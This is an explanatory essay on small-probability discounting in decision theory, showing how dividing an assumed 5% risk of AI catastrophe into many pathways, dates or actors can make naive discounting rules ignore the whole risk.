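# How dividing AI catastrophe into small risks affects rules that ignore small probabilities

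## What it means to ignore small probabilities

Small-probability discounting is a family of rules in decision theory for choosing under uncertainty. An agent who follows such a rule treats any probability below some threshold as zero. The idea dates to the early eighteenth century, and several philosophers have revived it since the 2010s as a way to resist bets that offer a tiny chance of an enormous prize. However, whether a possibility falls below the threshold can depend on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. Almost any risk, including the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction, can be divided into risks that look small.

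### Expected utility and long shots

Discounting modifies an older rule, expected utility maximization, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (roughly, of choosing well given one's aims). Utility is a number that measures how good the agent considers an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose a bet on a fair die pays $12 on a five or a six and nothing otherwise, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. The expected utility is 1/3 × 12 + 2/3 × 0 = 4, so an expected utility maximizer would pay up to $4 to play.

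This seems sensible enough at ordinary odds but causes trouble at extreme ones. The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, a case that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009. In the version in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022), a stranger asks you for a little money and offers in return to use magic to give you 10^18 more happy days of life in a place called the Seventh Dimension. If the money is worth one happy day to you, you should pay as soon as you think the stranger has a better than 1 in 10^18 chance of telling the truth. If you are more sceptical than that, the stranger can name a bigger number. As long as utility has no upper limit and you give some credence to the stranger's being able to deliver any finite amount, some promise will be large enough that you should pay.

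Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, gives a case that relies less on magic and looks more like an ordinary funding decision. A donor can give to an anti-malaria charity that will certainly save a thousand lives, or to research on a mythical substance that has a 10^-18 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives and will otherwise achieve nothing. The expected value of the research is 10^-18 × 10^27 = 10^9 lives, a million times that of the charity. Barrett finds it extremely counterintuitive that the donor should therefore fund the research.

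Fanaticism is the view that, for any probability p above zero and any finite utility u, there is some larger utility U such that a chance p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting u for certain. A mirror-image claim applies to bad outcomes. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, an article in an online textbook on utilitarianism, gives the example that a fanatic should give up a guaranteed utopia, however good, for a minuscule chance of a sufficiently better one.

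Fanaticism has serious defenders, and their arguments are better than the examples above might suggest. In one of them, you have a year to live and the devil offers you ten years instead, with probability 0.999. If you accept, he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks good because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers your chance of getting it by only a tenth of a percent. But after 50,000 trades, as Kosonen notes, you have swapped a sure year for a 0.999^50,000 chance of 10^50,000 years. That chance is about 2 in 10^22, so you will almost certainly die shortly afterwards. Anyone who rejects the final position has to reject one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

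There are two main ways to stop tiny chances of huge payoffs from dominating a decision. The first is to put a ceiling on utility, so that no prize is large enough to make up for terrible odds. Barrett objects that a ceiling limits the weight of large stakes at any odds, not just at tiny ones. If the research project's chance of success rose from 10^-18 to 0.9, it would seem clearly better than the charity. But if saving a thousand lives already brings total utility close to the ceiling, the charity still comes out ahead. The second way is to ignore very small probabilities.

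### Naive discounting

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring very small probabilities, however large the payoffs attached to them, in response to a puzzle he devised, the St. Petersburg game. In its usual form, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player $2^n, where n is the number of flips. There is a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8 and so on without end. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected payout, which is therefore infinite. Yet Bernoulli observed that no sensible person would give even 20 coins to play.

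The simplest precise version of the suggestion is naive discounting. It takes three steps:

1. Fix a discounting threshold t, and drop every outcome whose own probability is below t.
2. Divide the probability of each remaining outcome by the total probability that remains, so that the probabilities again sum to one.
3. Choose the option with the highest expected utility on these new probabilities.

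The discounted value of an option is Σ p(o)u(o) / Σ p(o), where o is an outcome, p(o) its probability and u(o) its utility, and both sums run only over outcomes with p(o) at or above the threshold t. Dividing by Σ p(o) makes the remaining probabilities sum to one. The rule amounts to supposing that nothing very improbable will happen and then reasoning as usual. In Pascal's mugging, it excludes the outcome in which the stranger delivers and treats losing your money as certain if you pay, so you refuse.

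Defenders disagree about how strong the rule is. Kosonen reports that Bradley Monton (2019) thinks rationality requires discounting small probabilities, while Nicholas Smith (2014) defended only the claim that rationality permits it. Smith also lets the threshold vary with the situation. He thinks the rule might not apply to options with finitely many possible outcomes, in which case it would not cover many real decisions.

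Naive discounting is the crudest of these rules. Kosonen and Barrett both prefer to examine more careful versions, such as tail discounting, which removes a small share of probability from the best and worst ends of an option's range of outcomes instead of ignoring individual outcomes. But the naive rule is the natural place to begin, since most people seem to have it in mind when they call a risk too small to worry about.

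Any cut-off also has a drawback. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that an agent who excludes a possibility becomes indifferent to how improbable it is and how bad it would be. The agent treats a risk just below the cut-off the same as one a thousand times smaller.

### Where the threshold should be

The best-known early proposal comes from the French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon, whose 1777 essay is translated in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010). Buffon wanted to find a probability that reasonable people actually disregard, and he looked to the fear of death because he thought it was the strongest fear. His mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a 56-year-old man would survive the next 24 hours, yet healthy men of that age do not spend the day afraid of dying. He concluded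 that "any equal or smaller probability must be regarded as zero", and rounded the figure to 1 in 10,000. On Buffon's view, a man holding one ticket in a lottery with a single prize and ten thousand blanks therefore has no reason to hope.

Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, liked the method but thought it led to a smaller number. He suggested 1 in 100,000 because the tables include people who are already ill, and the ill worry about dying today. Buffon conceded that a healthy man's odds were probably somewhat better than his figure, but doubted that they were ten times better. The historian Edward Gibbon raised a more basic objection in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*. He granted that people disregard the chance of dying today, but attributed this to thoughtlessness. He asked whether we would be perfectly easy if the state held a public lottery to choose someone for immediate death and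 our name was on one of the ten thousand tickets. Presumably we would not be, so the fact that people ignore a probability is, at best, weak evidence that they ought to.

Another oddity in Buffon's argument is that his threshold is the risk of death *in a day*. At the same daily rate, the man's risk of dying within a year is about 3.5%. That is hundreds of times the threshold, and a prudent man with dependants might well plan for it. If Buffon had chosen an hour or a month instead, he would have obtained a different threshold.

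The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician of the next generation, proposed a threshold of 1 in 144,768. According to Kosonen, who draws on Monton's account, this was the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within 24 hours, which Condorcet thought would worry nobody. Monton's own threshold is far lower. He considers the chance that a fair coin lands tails at least fifty times in a row negligible, which puts his threshold between 1 in 2^50 and 1 in 2^51, or about 1 in 2 quadrillion. He also thinks the threshold is subjective within reason, so different people may rationally set different ones.

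Buffon's threshold is roughly 200 billion times Monton's. An old treatise, *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, compared Buffon's threshold with Condorcet's and dismissed all such fractions as arbitrary. Kosonen adds that no threshold excludes all and only the objectionable gambles. With Monton's threshold and no upper limit on utility, a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough prize still beats any sure good, which hardly seems less fanatical than pursuing a slightly smaller chance. A vague threshold might reduce the problem somewhat.

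### Outcomes, states and partitions

So far we have discussed "outcomes" as if it were obvious what counts as one. Barrett asks what we should be discounting tiny probabilities of.

An outcome is what results from an option. A state is a way the world might be that, together with the option chosen, determines the outcome. The die bet has six states, one for each face, each with probability 1/6. If only the money matters, it has two outcomes, winning $12 (probability 1/3) and winning nothing (probability 2/3). A partition divides the possibilities into non-overlapping pieces that together cover them all. "Win" and "lose" form a partition of the die bet. "Win with a five", "win with a six" and "lose" form a finer partition, because it splits "win" in two.

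The choice of partition makes no difference to an expected utility maximizer, since the finer version gives 1/6 × 12 + 1/6 × 12 + 2/3 × 0, which is also 4. It does matter under naive discounting. With an absurdly high threshold of 20%, naive discounting keeps both outcomes of the coarse partition and values the bet at 4. On the finer partition, each way of winning has a probability of about 16.7%, so the rule ignores both. Only losing remains, with a rescaled probability of one, so the bet is worth nothing. If the losing outcome is also split by face, all six outcomes fall below the threshold, and the second step of the rule has nothing to rescale.

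This is partition dependence: a rule's verdict changes when someone divides the same possibilities differently. Treating outcomes with the same payoff as one, such as a five and a six, is a strong reply for the die, but it does not cover every case. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that draws a whole number at random from −1 up to some very large N and pays the player that many dollars. Only −1 loses money, and the game is clearly worth playing. Yet when N is large enough, every result has a probability below the threshold, and no two results pay the same. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, starts from lotteries of this kind and argues that discounters need a way to tell harmless improbable outcomes from troublesome ones.

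### A 5% risk in a hundred pieces

The rest of the discussion uses the example of AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or comparably irreversible harm caused by advanced AI, with an assumed probability of 5% over the next century and a discounting threshold t of 0.1%. Both numbers are illustrative. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the probability of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the same period at 1 in 10, an estimate Kosonen cites in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The threshold is ten times Buffon's, which keeps the arithmetic short.

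Lowering the threshold only means that the risk must be divided into smaller pieces to fall below it. Dividing the stipulated 5% risk into a little over 500 equal pieces puts each one below Buffon's threshold. In the same interview, Kosonen imagines dividing existential catastrophe by the hour in which it strikes. If the 5% is spread evenly, each hour has a probability of about 1 in 17.5 million, well below the thresholds of Buffon, Daniel Bernoulli and Condorcet. These hourly probabilities are still above Monton's threshold, but adding the outcomes of fifty unrelated coin tosses to each description of the catastrophe would bring them below it.

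With t at 0.1%, a hundred pieces are enough, and there are at least three ways to get them.

Someone might divide the catastrophe by pathway, listing a hundred mutually exclusive ways it could happen, each with a probability of 0.05%, which is below t. A naive discounter who works from this list ignores every pathway and treats the 95% chance of no catastrophe as a certainty, even though the world and the options are the same and only the description of a single decision has changed.

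Dividing the risk by year raises the question of how to group decisions over time. If a 5% risk over a century is the same each year for as long as no catastrophe has occurred, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.0513%. (A hundred of these yearly risks add up to slightly more than 5% because each assumes survival until that year.) A government that reviews its AI policy every January could compare one year's risk with the threshold each time and never act. Seatbelts raise the same problem. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100, and suggests seeing the decision to buckle up for one drive as part of a general commitment to reducing that larger risk. Smith and Monton likewise hold that agents should evaluate relevantly similar choices together.

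The third division is by actor. Suppose a hundred developers each have an independent chance of about 0.0513% of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − 0.000513)^100, which is 5% again. Each developer can truthfully report that its own contribution is below the threshold, even though a regulator looking at all hundred would find a total risk fifty times the threshold. The developers and the regulator agree on every probability but differ on whose decision is being assessed, and a better way of describing outcomes would not obviously settle that.

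## Splitting AI catastrophe by pathway

Suppose a government can fund a safety programme that would halve the 5% risk of AI catastrophe. A future without catastrophe is worth 100 units of utility, and a catastrophe is worth 0. Funding the programme reduces the value of a future without catastrophe to 99. Expected utility is 0.95 × 100 = 95 without the programme and 0.975 × 99, or about 96.5, with it, so the government should fund it. A naive discounter who treats catastrophe as a single outcome makes almost the same calculation and agrees, since 5% and 2.5% are both far above the threshold of 0.1%.

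An adviser now replaces the single entry "catastrophe" with the list of a hundred pathways described earlier, each with a probability of 0.05%, or 0.025% if the government funds the programme. The naive discounter drops all hundred in both cases and treats the safe future as certain. Doing nothing is then worth 100 and the programme is worth 99, so the government doesn't fund it. Yet the adviser's list is accurate, and the programme would prevent as much harm as before. The result would be the same if the catastrophe's utility were minus one billion, because the naive discounter leaves dropped outcomes out of the sum.

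The same list would also lead the government to accept a reckless plan. Suppose rapid deployment would make a safe future worth 101 instead of 100 but raise the total risk to 9%. Each pathway would then have a probability of 0.09%, still below the threshold, so the naive discounter would compare 101 with 100 and approve the plan. If the catastrophe is treated as a single risk, the plan is worth 0.91 × 101, or about 91.9, compared with 95 for leaving things alone. Barrington also points out that agents who have excluded a state will not take any bet on it, because they have given it a probability of zero. A government that had excluded all hundred pathways would therefore spend nothing on a shelter or an emergency shutdown system useful only in a catastrophe.

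Splitting can also lead to fatalism. Suppose the adviser keeps catastrophe as a single outcome and divides the safe future into a thousand equally likely versions, each with a probability of 0.095%. The naive discounter now ignores every safe future and treats catastrophe as certain, so the programme again looks pointless. In practice, people who write about risks probably divide bad outcomes more finely than good ones, so complacency seems the more likely mistake.

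As with the die bet, splitting both sides finely enough leaves the rule with nothing to count. Beckstead and Thomas make this point in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* with a threshold of one in a billion and a devil who offers a certain year of happy life. That offer can be described as a single payoff with a probability of one, or as a trillion slightly different payoffs, each with a probability below the threshold. They find it implausible that this redescription should matter much, and partly for this reason they consider the common formulation of discounting "fatally flawed".

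### How many pieces it takes

Suppose a risk with total probability P is divided into n equal pieces, each with probability P/n. Naive discounting ignores every piece when P/n is below the threshold t, or equivalently when n > P/t.

Making the pieces unequal doesn't reduce the number needed to bring every piece below the threshold. If all n pieces have probabilities below t, their sum P must be less than n × t, so n must still be greater than P/t. A coarser division always leaves at least one piece at or above the threshold, but the naive discounter may ignore all the others. If one pathway has a probability of 1% and eighty others share the remaining 4% equally, each of the eighty has a probability of 0.05%, and the naive discounter ignores four fifths of the risk.

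The table applies the condition to a 5% risk at the thresholds introduced earlier. Adding the result of an unrelated coin toss to the description of the catastrophe doubles the number of pieces and halves the probability of each. The last column gives the number of tosses needed to produce enough pieces.

| Threshold | t | P/t for P = 5% | Coin tosses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 6 |
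| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 9 |
| Daniel Bernoulli | 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | about 7,240 | 13 |
| Monton | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | about 10^14 | 47 |

At the running example's threshold, 50 equal pieces would each have a probability exactly at the threshold and still count, so it takes 51 for the rule to ignore the whole risk. Monton's threshold requires roughly a hundred trillion pieces. Nobody will ever list that many, but a description with 47 yes-or-no details generates them, and any realistic account of how a catastrophe unfolds contains far more detail than that.

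Under this condition, adding a single pathway can also change the result completely. With Ord's 2020 estimate of 1 in 10 for AI and t still at 0.1%, a list of 100 equally likely pathways gives each a probability of exactly 0.1%, and the naive discounter counts the full 10%. With 101 pathways, each falls below t, and the discounter counts none of the 10%. It is hard to believe that a government's AI policy should depend on whether an analyst drew one more distinction.

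### The Outcome Individuation Problem

Kosonen calls this the Outcome Individuation Problem. If we describe outcomes in too much detail, they all have negligible probabilities, and it is unclear whether there is a privileged way of describing them that avoids this.

Her example contrasts two lists. One includes "human extinction from an asteroid impact in the next 100 years" and "extinction-level pandemic in the next 100 years". She thinks some of the risks on that list are plausibly too large to ignore. The other list divides the asteroid risk into single hours, so every entry might be negligible. She sees no obvious reason to prefer one list to the other.

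AI is perhaps a better illustration than asteroids. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets at 1 in 1,000,000 over the century. That is already below the thresholds of Buffon, Daniel Bernoulli and Condorcet, so anyone who adopts those thresholds can ignore the risk without splitting it. Ord's estimate for AI is 1 in 10, a hundred times the running example's threshold, so it can be ignored only if it is split. Kosonen cites lower estimates in her survey of the literature. A 2018 expert survey gave a median of 5% for an AI-driven catastrophe, and another estimate is at least 1 in 1,000, which its proponents regard as very conservative. Even 1 in 1,000 is ten times Buffon's threshold, but if that risk were split into eleven equal parts, each part would fall below the threshold.

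Kosonen says that a solution should not tell us to ignore a total existential risk of 1 in 6, which is Ord's figure for all causes together, or a 1 in 10 risk from AI. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she says that ignoring a high total risk because someone has described it hour by hour would be "mad". This seems right, but it only helps us test a proposed partition, not find one. The test is also less helpful when the total is smaller. Nearly everyone will agree that a 10% chance of extinction should count, but intuition is a weaker guide if the total is 0.2% and a natural-looking list divides it into three equal pathways, which is the kind of case the threshold was supposed to settle.

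Pruss considers a more charitable reading of the rule, on which the agent ignores improbable possibilities only until their combined probability reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1%, the government could ignore two of its hundred pathways but would have to consider the other 98, so it would still take most of the risk into account. Pruss objects that this reading leaves the theory radically underdetermined, since it does not say which possibilities to ignore. The choice hardly matters if all hundred pathways are equally bad, but it matters more if they differ in severity or if the agent may ignore unlikely good outcomes instead.

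### More detail and more stories

Dividing AI catastrophe by pathway seems less contrived than dividing it by coin toss or by hour, because people have good practical reasons to distinguish pathways. A biologist and a computer security specialist, for example, need to know different things about how AI might cause a disaster.

An analyst could classify AI catastrophes using three questions. The first is what does the main damage: a pandemic, a war, a collapse of infrastructure, a seizure of power by an AI system, or a gradual loss of human control over institutions. The second is who was running the system: a company, a government, a criminal group, or nobody with the authority to run it. The third is which safeguard failed first: training, testing, security, monitoring, or shutdown. The answers combine into 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 pathways. If the total risk is 5%, the average pathway has a probability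 of 0.05%. All three questions are reasonable, and adding a fourth with only two answers would bring the number of pathways to 200.

As someone builds a list like this, each story becomes less probable because it gains detail, while the stories' combined probability rises because there are more of them. These two effects are easy to confuse, but engineers separate them with fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes. As a University of Nottingham presentation on the method explains, an OR gate marks an event that occurs if at least one of its inputs does, while an AND gate marks an event that needs all of them. Adding a cause to an OR gate can therefore only make the event more likely, while adding a condition to an AND gate can only make it less likely.

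Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI helps somebody cause a catastrophic pandemic. If a lone extremist is responsible in a fifth of those cases, the probability of that scenario is 0.2%. If the extremist uses a stolen model in a quarter of those, the probability falls to 0.05%, which is below the threshold. But the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic is still 1%. The other 0.95% comes from cases in which a group is responsible, or in which the extremist did not use a stolen model. A critic who concludes that the danger is negligible because one detailed scenario is improbable has ignored all of these other cases.

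Tversky and Kahneman (1983) state the underlying principle that the probability of an event equals the sum of the probabilities of its disjoint outcomes. They mention the three ways of rolling a total of ten with two dice. Each has a probability of 1/36 (about 2.8%), and together they have a probability of 1/12 (about 8.3%).

"Disjoint" is an important qualification, because pathways to AI catastrophe often overlap. A criminal group might use AI to start a pandemic while a different AI system is escaping human control. Suppose misuse has a probability of 3%, loss of control also has a probability of 3%, and there is a 1% chance that both occur. Adding the first two figures gives 6%, which counts the overlap twice. The correct total is

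P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 3% + 3% − 1% = 5%.

We can turn the two pathways into a partition by listing misuse alone (2%), loss of control alone (2%) and both together (1%). These add up to 5% without any correction for overlap.

Removing the overlap can itself push a risk below the threshold. If misuse and loss of control each have a probability of 0.12%, and both occur with a probability of 0.06%, then each pathway is above 0.1% and the combined risk is 0.18%. One exclusive list has three entries, "misuse alone", "loss of control alone" and "both", each with a probability of 0.06%, and the naive discounter ignores all three. Another valid list has two entries, "misuse, with or without loss of control" at 0.12% and "loss of control without misuse" at 0.06%, and the discounter ignores only the second. The same risk therefore counts as 0.18% if it is left undivided, about 0.12%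 with the two-entry list, and zero with the three-entry list. These differences arise without anyone adding irrelevant detail, because summing requires exclusive categories and there is more than one correct way to produce them.

### How splitting changes the estimates themselves

In all of these examples, the probabilities stay fixed while the descriptions change. But real estimates of AI risk rely heavily on human judgement, and the way a risk is described affects the probability people give it.

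Decision theorists use "partition dependence" to criticise rules whose verdicts change when the same possibilities are divided differently, even though the probabilities stay the same. Psychologists use the term for assessed probabilities that change with the list of events an assessor is given. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found a systematic bias towards spreading probability evenly over the listed events. They suggest that a typical assessor starts by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjusts too little. Someone given only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" would start at 50% for each. If the list instead contained a hundred pathways to catastrophe and "no catastrophe", they would start at 1/101 for each entry, or about 99% for catastrophe overall. A sensible assessor would then lower that total a long way, but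 might still leave it too high.

In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) argue more generally that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Unpacking a description into specific possibilities tends to raise its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative tends to lower it. "Death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident" generally seems more likely than "death due to an accident", although the two describe the same event.

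Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 junior doctors at Stanford, who read a description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of the doctors estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half received a longer list that added appendicitis and two other diagnoses before "none of the above". The researchers told both groups that the patient had only one condition and that the probabilities should add up to 100%. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%. Part of the increase came from gastroenteritis, which doctors gave an average of 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

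In another experiment, 52 experienced physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each physician judged just one of four possible futures, and the average estimates were:

- 14% for dying in hospital
- 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year
- 55% for living between one and ten years
- 69% for living more than ten years

Exactly one of these had to happen, so the figures should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. The effect disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Among 149 medical students in Toronto, those asked about survival in hospital gave an average of 78% and those asked about death gave an average of 21%, for a total of 99%. This counts against the simple explanation that people exaggerate the probability of whatever they are asked about.

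The size of the effect seems to depend on how the risk is split. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports an experiment in which people evaluated diagrams of why a car fails to start. A branch seemed more important to people when it was presented in pieces, while adding detail had only small effects. A long list of separate pathways might therefore inflate estimates more than a detailed account of a few.

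The higher estimate may sometimes be the better one. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that the longer list may have reminded the Stanford doctors of diseases they had overlooked, in which case unpacking could have improved their judgement. The Tel Aviv estimates are harder to defend, because the four averages cannot all be right and every one was above the frequency reported in the medical literature. No such frequencies exist for AI catastrophe, so a higher estimate after unpacking could mean that people corrected an oversight, inflated the total or did some of each.

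More detail also affected people's decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether they would order a brain scan for a woman with a fever and headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% said yes, compared with 32% when it also listed several more serious conditions. The longer list made the students more cautious, which is the opposite of its effect on the naive discounter in the safety programme example.

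Both effects can occur in the same risk assessment. Suppose a forecasting team assigns each of the hundred pathways to a different specialist, much as the Tel Aviv researchers gave each physician a single prognosis. If looking at one pathway in isolation raises the average estimate from 0.05% to 0.08%, the estimates will add up to 8% instead of 5%. But each estimate is still below the 0.1% threshold, so a company that discounts naively, comparing each threat with the threshold separately, will treat the risk as zero. The team could publish a total of 8% while the company ignores the risk entirely. If the specialists had estimated 0.1% each, the company would have had to count the full 10%.

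Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. For AI, that would mean listing the ways the century could go well as carefully as the ways it could go badly. This would probably improve the estimates, but naive discounting would still fail, because each good future in a sufficiently detailed list would fall below the threshold too. The discounter would have to add the pathways' probabilities together before applying the threshold, and the rule provides no way to decide which pathways to group.

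## Whether there is a correct way to divide outcomes

A naive discounter could avoid these problems with a principle that settles, before anyone applies the threshold, which possibilities count as a single outcome. The principle would have to group the hundred pathways to AI catastrophe together without grouping possibilities that should be separate. Philosophers have stated two such principles, and ordinary ways of classifying risks suggest a few more.

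### Individuation by preference

Kosonen thinks the most obvious non-arbitrary principle is individuation by preference, which treats two outcomes as distinct if and only if the agent prefers one to the other. In effect, there is one outcome for each level of utility. For example, someone who is indifferent between winning a dollar and eating an apple would treat "a dollar or an apple" as one outcome and compare the sum of the two probabilities with the threshold.

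This principle solves the problem of the adviser's list in the safety programme example. Every pathway on the list led to a catastrophe worth 0, so the government has no preference among them, and the principle merges them into a single outcome with a probability of 5%. Adding coin tosses to the description doesn't change this, because nobody cares how an unrelated coin lands. The principle also lets discounters refuse to pay in Pascal's mugging, because an outcome as good as 10^18 happy days is very unlikely and stays below the threshold.

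However, the pathways in the example were equally bad only by assumption. Real catastrophes would differ at least in their dates, and a later one is slightly less bad. If eight billion people die a day later, they live about 22 million more years in total. Anyone who thinks those lives are worth living will prefer the later date, so each day counts as a separate outcome. A 5% risk spread evenly over the days of a century comes to about 1 in 730,000 per day, which is below the thresholds of Buffon, Daniel Bernoulli and Condorcet. Getting below Monton's threshold would require dividing the century into slices of about 25 microseconds. Even a delay that short would give eight billion people more than two extra days of life in total.

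Kosonen points out that individuating outcomes by preference makes human extinction on 15 February 2022 a different outcome from human extinction on 16 February 2022. Every extinction outcome might then have a negligible probability even if the total risk is arbitrarily high, so she calls it absurd to divide outcomes this way and then ignore those with small probabilities. Elsewhere in the same thesis, she treats individuation by preference as a solution except where every outcome has a probability of zero. The extinction example suggests that it also fails when the probabilities are small but not zero.

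Barrington gets the same result from a small difference in severity. Two military commanders, Boris and Doris, each have an absolute duty not to kill civilians but may ignore risks below 0.3%. Each wants to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning. If Boris's malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 people inside. If Doris's does, it will hit one of two buildings, equally likely, with 99 people in one and 101 in the other. Boris is not allowed to fire, but Doris is, because each of her two bad outcomes has a probability of only 0.2%. Barrington notes that the commanders strictly face two different situations, rather than one situation described in two ways. Each describes their own correctly, so requiring the right description would not change the result.

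### Reasons for a preference

Kosonen contrasts her principle, individuation by preference, with a similar one from the philosopher John Broome, individuation by justifiers. Broome counts two outcomes as distinct exactly when some difference between them would make it rational to prefer one to the other. The two principles differ when someone has a preference for no good reason. For example, a minister who would rather the world ended on a Tuesday has to distinguish Tuesday catastrophes from others under Kosonen's principle, but not under Broome's.

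Broome's principle still allows extinction to be divided by date, since 22 million years of human life is about as good a reason for a preference as there could be. It can even divide a risk more finely than the agent's own preferences do. An official who cares about nothing after her retirement is indifferent between extinction in 2090 and extinction in 2091, so individuation by preference treats them as one outcome, while individuation by justifiers separates them because it would be rational for her to care about the difference.

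The principle also makes the result depend on disputed questions in ethics. Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that an AI system kills everyone by accident and a 0.09% chance that someone uses one to kill everyone deliberately, on the same day and with the same suffering. People who think that only welfare matters will see no reason to prefer one to the other, so they will count one outcome with a probability of 0.18%. People who think it is worse to be murdered than to die in an accident will count two outcomes, each below the threshold of 0.1%. It seems perverse that someone who sees an additional evil in one outcome should ignore both.

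### Causes and remedies

People who work on risks usually divide them by cause, as Ord does in giving separate estimates for asteroids, engineered pandemics and AI. But every catastrophe has causes at several levels. An engineer might blame an AI catastrophe on a flaw in training, a regulator on a missed inspection, and a historian on competition between two countries. All three could be right. If the historian lists three possible causes and the engineer lists a hundred, a government that discounts naively would act on the 5% risk if it used the historian's list but could ignore it if it used the engineer's. Which list suits someone depends on what they want to explain, and that has little to do with whether the risk is worth reducing.

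Dividing outcomes by remedy is more promising, because it ties the division to the decision being made. Two pathways belong to the same outcome if the same measure would prevent both. A decision-maker evaluating a general safety programme that reduces the probability of all hundred pathways would then correctly treat them as a single 5% risk.

The problem is that the available remedies change. Suppose that at first the only way to reduce the risk is to delay the development of advanced AI, which would make every pathway less likely. A government that ignores small probabilities then treats the catastrophe as one outcome and takes it seriously. Researchers later invent a hundred cheap safeguards, each of which eliminates one pathway. Each safeguard addresses a risk of only 0.05%, so the government buys none of them and does less about the catastrophe than before, even though its options have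 improved.

There is also no obvious way to compare the two kinds of measure. If delay and the safeguards are both available, the government would need to group the pathways together when assessing delay and separate them when assessing the safeguards. It could treat the safeguards as a single package, but then its judgment of each one would depend on which others were in the package.

### Lowering the threshold when everything falls below it

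If two outcomes count as different whenever an agent prefers one to the other, good futures are divided as well as bad ones, since no two of them are likely to be worth exactly the same. That can leave every outcome with a probability below the threshold. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) thinks this possibility makes the simplest fixed thresholds unworkable. Kosonen considers the reply that agents could lower their threshold until at least some outcomes are above it.

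Lowering the threshold gives the discounter some outcomes to consider, but it may still exclude the catastrophes. Suppose there are a thousand safe futures, each with a probability of 0.095%, and a hundred catastrophes, each with a probability of 0.05%. If the threshold drops from 0.1% to 0.095%, the discounter counts all of the safe futures but none of the catastrophes, and so still ignores a 5% total chance of catastrophe.

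Dividing outcomes finely can also make an option look worse when it has been improved. Barrington introduces a third commander, Morris, whose missile has slightly less than a 0.3% chance of malfunctioning. This is below the threshold of 0.3%, so Morris may ignore the risk and fire. Suppose Morris will also win one of a thousand prizes, all of different values, if the missile works. Each prize has a probability of just under 0.1%, so every outcome of firing is now below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to count the prizes means counting the malfunction too, because it is more probable than any of them. Morris may therefore fire without the lottery but not with it, even though the lottery can only benefit Morris. Decisions about AI nearly always involve something like this lottery, because nobody knows exactly how good the future will be if things go well.

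Barrington has a more general objection to moving the threshold. In one example, a doctor with an absolute duty not to kill patients has a vaccine with a 1 in 100 million chance of being lethal. With a threshold of 1 in 50 million, the doctor ignores that risk and prefers giving the vaccine to giving nothing. A safer vaccine then arrives with a 1 in a billion risk. If the doctor wants to rank it first and so lowers the threshold to between the two risks, the new vaccine ranks first, but the old one now ranks below giving nothing. This violates the principle that adding an option should not change how an agent ranks the existing options. The doctor lowers the threshold for a different reason from Morris, but the same violation could occur if one option with very finely divided payoffs lowered the threshold for a whole decision.

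In some cases, every possible outcome has a probability below any threshold above zero. Kosonen imagines throwing an ideally shaped dart at a dartboard on which each point results in a different utility. The probability of hitting any particular point may be zero, yet it would be a mistake to ignore every possible result of the throw. She adds that someone might not worry about this, since such cases are rare in practice. But if time is continuous, as it plausibly is, dividing outcomes by the exact moment a catastrophe happens raises the same problem.

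### Rounding values into bands

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests a way to handle cases like the dartboard. Suppose a payoff is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Each number has a probability of zero, but a range of neighbouring numbers can have a probability that meets the threshold. The discounter could divide the numbers into ranges and apply the threshold to the total probability of each range. With a threshold of 0.1%, the discounter could use a thousand ranges of width 0.001, each of which would count because its probability would be exactly 0.1%.

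Bands also seem to match how people think. Most of us would group a catastrophe on a Monday with one on the following Tuesday, even if we slightly preferred the later one.

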